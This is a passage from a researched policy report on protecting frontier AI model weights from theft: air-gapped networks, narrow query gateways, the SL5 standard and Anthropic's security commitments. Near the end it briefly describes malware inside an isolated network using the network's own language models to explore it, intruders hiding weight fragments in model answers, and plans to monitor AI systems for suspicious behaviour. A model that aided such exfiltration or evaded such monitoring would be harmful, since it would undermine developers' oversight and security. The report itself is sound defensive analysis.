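A thief who can't get into the training site can attack the machines that run the service, which hold an exported copy of the same finished weights. If the company releases a model a month after training it, the air gap adds only a month of protection for that model over ordinary security. It still protects unreleased models and makes it harder to sabotage a model during training.

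The arrangement makes more sense for a company that keeps its best model to itself. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a company close to fully automating its AI research would earn more from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them. It could keep the strongest model on the isolated network and sell a weaker one. But a competitor might release a model of similar strength, and the company would then have to choose between losing customers and giving up the air gap.

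### A narrow gateway for queries

A company could instead leave the weights on a closed network and let only questions and answers through. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's earlier safety plans, mentions "green lines", limited remote connections to an otherwise isolated network. The simplest gateway of this kind is a device that passes text in both directions and blocks everything else. A network connected this way has no air gap in Shirey's sense.

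The gateway is exposed to attack because it has to process whatever outsiders send. An attacker who collects enough of the model's answers can train another model to imitate it, a technique called distillation, without access to the weights. Someone with a stolen password can also use the model from outside. An intruder who controls the cluster could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, as explained in the section on file size.

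A gateway suits a company's staff better than the public because there are fewer staff to serve. As calculated earlier, 32 kilobytes a second is enough to send about 90,000 people 5,000 words a day each. Within the same limit, a company of 4,500 people could send each of them 100,000 words a day. That is more than anyone would read, though an AI agent writing code might well use it up.

### Encrypted links between isolated sites

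The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows encrypted lines between sites, so researchers don't have to move near the data centre. But an attacker who gets into one office gains access to the wider network at every site, though not to the enclaves. Each new office also adds doors, cleaners and deliveries for the company to control.

Links of this kind do not solve the problem of training one model at several sites. In ordinary training, the machines keep exchanging corrections to the weights, called gradients, so that they all work on the same version. For the one-trillion-parameter model used earlier, a full set of gradients is about a terabyte at one byte each. Sites that exchanged a set every ten seconds would make 8,640 exchanges a day. Under RAND's SL4 limit of 5% of the weights a year, a single exchange would take 20 years.

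Exchanges this large would have to go by encrypted drive. The draft offers one "speculative" way to train under this rule, using reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. The sites would exchange gradients once a day. They could perhaps work separately for longer in this kind of training, but the draft concedes that training across several sites may prove infeasible. Couriers would also have to carry the drives every day, so the model's security would depend partly on them and on whoever holds the keys.

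### Copies on a customer's isolated network

Some customers want an air gap to protect their own data. In the MIT report *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped AI systems because of concerns about the privacy and control of users' data, in applications from customer service to military strategy. An agency that runs a model on its own isolated network can keep its questions there instead of sending them over the internet and trusting the company that runs the model.

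This protects the customer's data, but the developer has to hand over a copy of the weights or a sealed machine that contains them, which creates one more place to steal them from. The safety of that copy depends on the customer's guards, staff and suppliers. An intelligence agency may protect it better than the developer could, while an ordinary company may do much worse. The developer also can't monitor how the customer uses the model unless the customer sends out records.

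Government sites might also protect models for developers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo proposed that the US Defense or Energy Department build or fund small, highly secure pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. These sites could handle sensitive government work and, in an emergency, take in a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was too dangerous to leave where it was. Moving the model would not help if someone had already stolen it.

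### From RAND's judgement to the SL5 timetable

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, but it thought the missing pieces needed development and construction rather than scientific breakthroughs. It expected some of this work to take years. RAND had deliberately left out measures that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown.

The SL5 Task Force has since set a target of 2028 or 2029 for having the option available, though no company has to take it up. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

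The draft expresses less confidence than RAND about the science, because the screening it describes for incoming data depends on research breakthroughs. Screening is one of its three main open questions, along with private vetting and long-distance lines.

An appendix to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adds more practical questions, including these:

- Will accelerators with the necessary security features be on sale in time?
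- Can the hardware check every operation in ordinary training and research, or only in simpler work?
- Is commercially certified encryption strong enough, or does SL5 need equipment approved by the NSA for classified material?
- How much data may leave an enclave?
- How can a link stay in service if its encryption devices shut it down whenever they fail?
- How should a company screen foreign staff and those in overseas offices?

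The first of these is the most urgent, because chip makers need years to add security features. A company can change its output limit or its vetting rules much later.

The timetable may also be too slow. The SL5 Task Force warns on its introductory page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research. Anthropic considers it plausible in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. If both are right, the models that most need SL5 will exist for a year or more before any company can provide it.

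### A national effort

Nevo thinks companies will not close this gap by themselves, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and so spend too little on preventing one. A company also falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. He proposes a two-to-three-year government "sprint", coordinated by the White House, to develop the hardware, software, vetting and buildings for SL5.

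After the pilot sites, the government would spend tens of billions of dollars building full-scale data centres. It would own them and run them with private partners, much as the Energy Department runs its national laboratories. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack strategically important AI systems the way a hostile state might, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception.

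Nevo presents all this as a way to have the tools ready, without requiring anyone to use them yet. That makes the proposal easier for companies to accept, because developing a secure facility doesn't slow their current work. But the sprint could succeed and still leave the weights no safer if companies then decided the facilities were too inconvenient to use.

Companies also lack a suitable standard for the years before SL5. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It finds that the most common standards were not designed for these data centres, although many of their controls still apply.

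Security teams traditionally look for intruders mainly in the traffic entering and leaving the building. In a training cluster, however, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds too high for ordinary monitoring tools and over connections with no points where it can be inspected. An air gap would help with traffic that crosses the boundary, but it wouldn't show what a malicious program was doing inside.

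The analysis also warns about the management network, which administrators use to start machines, update firmware and assign work. An attacker who takes it over can spread through the whole cluster. Staff who detect an intruder may still hesitate to shut the cluster down because lost computing time is expensive. Until a dedicated standard exists, the analysis recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems, isolating the management network, and protecting checkpoints as strictly as the most sensitive systems.

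### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic publishes its security commitments in unusual detail, and they stop well short of SL5. The ASL-3 standard it introduced in May 2025 was aimed at non-state attackers. Anthropic also narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to withstand that month, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state or under pressure from one, so the standard would not have to withstand a spy like Ana Montes.

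The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or strengthen the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
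| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Experimental security projects; monitoring of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the right-hand column unilaterally, and promises to follow those recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had previously committed to pausing development if it could not put the required protections in place in time, so this was a large change. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could set the pace of AI development.

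The recommendation may also be too low. For AI that automates research, Anthropic wants to prevent theft by groups including those backed by "top-tier states", and expects this to require roughly SL4. RAND designed SL4 to withstand these states' standard operations, and SL5 to withstand the few operations they care about most. Stealing a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious candidate for one of those few.

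Anthropic has nevertheless begun to test what isolation would involve. In February 2026, its proposed projects included a very small "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks and matching physical security. In May it postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to focus on more conventional security improvements. It also said initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

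On 19 October it reported that it had built prototype environments and was working in them to measure lost productivity, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It had also listed the controls it would need and begun to introduce them, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The update gives no figure for lost productivity, and neither repeats nor withdraws the doubts from May. The prototypes could show how much an air gap slows work, but without guards, vetting and shielded rooms they can't show how well it keeps spies out.

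Other developers had promised less security when Nevo compared their policies in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both policies may have changed since.

### Is the protection worth the lost productivity?

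Supporters of strong isolation argue that partial measures leave too many people and machines able to reach the weights. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND answered that better interfaces could ease the conflict, because researchers who can run approved experiments through a restricted program may not need to read the weights.

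Some experts think isolation is a waste of effort because SL3 is enough, and others because nothing would stop a leading state. The second group claims more than the evidence supports, since Stuxnet got into an isolated site but did not have to bring a terabyte of data out.

The dispute over productivity matters because the size of the slowdown affects how likely theft must be for isolation to be worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose that isolation slows a company's research by 20%, so that after a year it is about 2.4 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Suppose also that a foreign rival is six months behind the company and would catch up completely by stealing the weights. If only the race with that rival matters and isolation always prevents theft, isolation is worthwhile when the yearly chance of theft without it is above 40% (2.4 ÷ 6). If isolation slows research by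 only 5%, the threshold falls to 10%.

These numbers are invented, and the true ones could differ greatly. If isolation prevents only half of thefts, both thresholds double. If a thief might use the model to kill people, a much smaller chance of theft would justify the delay. But the calculation shows why Anthropic's measurements matter. If a company could cut the slowdown from 20% to 5%, isolation would be justified at a quarter of the theft risk.

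AI tools could make it harder or easier to work behind an air gap. Engineers rely on these tools more each year, and most people reach them over the internet, so disconnecting its engineers would hurt an ordinary company more than it would have a few years ago. An AI company can run its own models inside the isolated network. Its researchers would lose other companies' tools, up-to-date online documentation and the outside services their agents use, but they would keep their most important AI assistant. If AI agents eventually did most of the research, fewer people would have to put up with the escorts and locked rooms.

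How much isolation disrupts work also depends on how much warning the company has. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, an online post addressed to a company's chief information security officer, argues that starting early would be less disruptive than waiting until security became critical, when engineers would have to use whatever the company could put together quickly. It suggests experimenting with a new office for employees who like to work from home. The company could use such an office to learn which tasks become slow or impossible on an isolated network while everyone else works as usual.

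### Attackers with AI systems of their own

More capable AI will probably make attacks on isolated networks easier to prepare. Nevo expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources in particular. RAND's experts gave their feasibility scores in 2024 or earlier, and a criminal group that lacked the skill to find unknown software flaws then may now be able to find some with an AI model's help. A company that chose SL3 because it worried only about such groups may need some of SL4's measures.

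*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, says that AI-assisted offensive hacking caused more changes in the report than any other subject, including changes to its appendix on protecting the weights. The post attributes this to work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. Greater hacking skill threatens the machines that serve customers more directly than it threatens an isolated network, which an attacker's model could not reach over the internet.

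An AI system might still help malware that has already reached an isolated network and has to work there without instructions. A program that included a language model could read file names and documentation and decide where to look next. A capable model is large and difficult to smuggle in, but an AI company's isolated network already contains capable models and the processors to run them, which a malicious program might use. The company should therefore log and restrict model use by programs inside the network as well as by people.

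AI could also help attackers choose which employees to approach and write a convincing message to each. But someone would still have to carry a drive past the guards, and even a more capable AI could not increase the data rate of a slow cable.

Defenders can use the same technology to search for flaws in their own software and to read logs that no human team has time for. Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and have AI systems check them for signs of intruders and of suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Nevo worries that attackers will adopt new tools faster, because defenders have to test and approve each one before relying on it. That delay would be longest on an isolated network, where every new tool has to come in through the transfer station.
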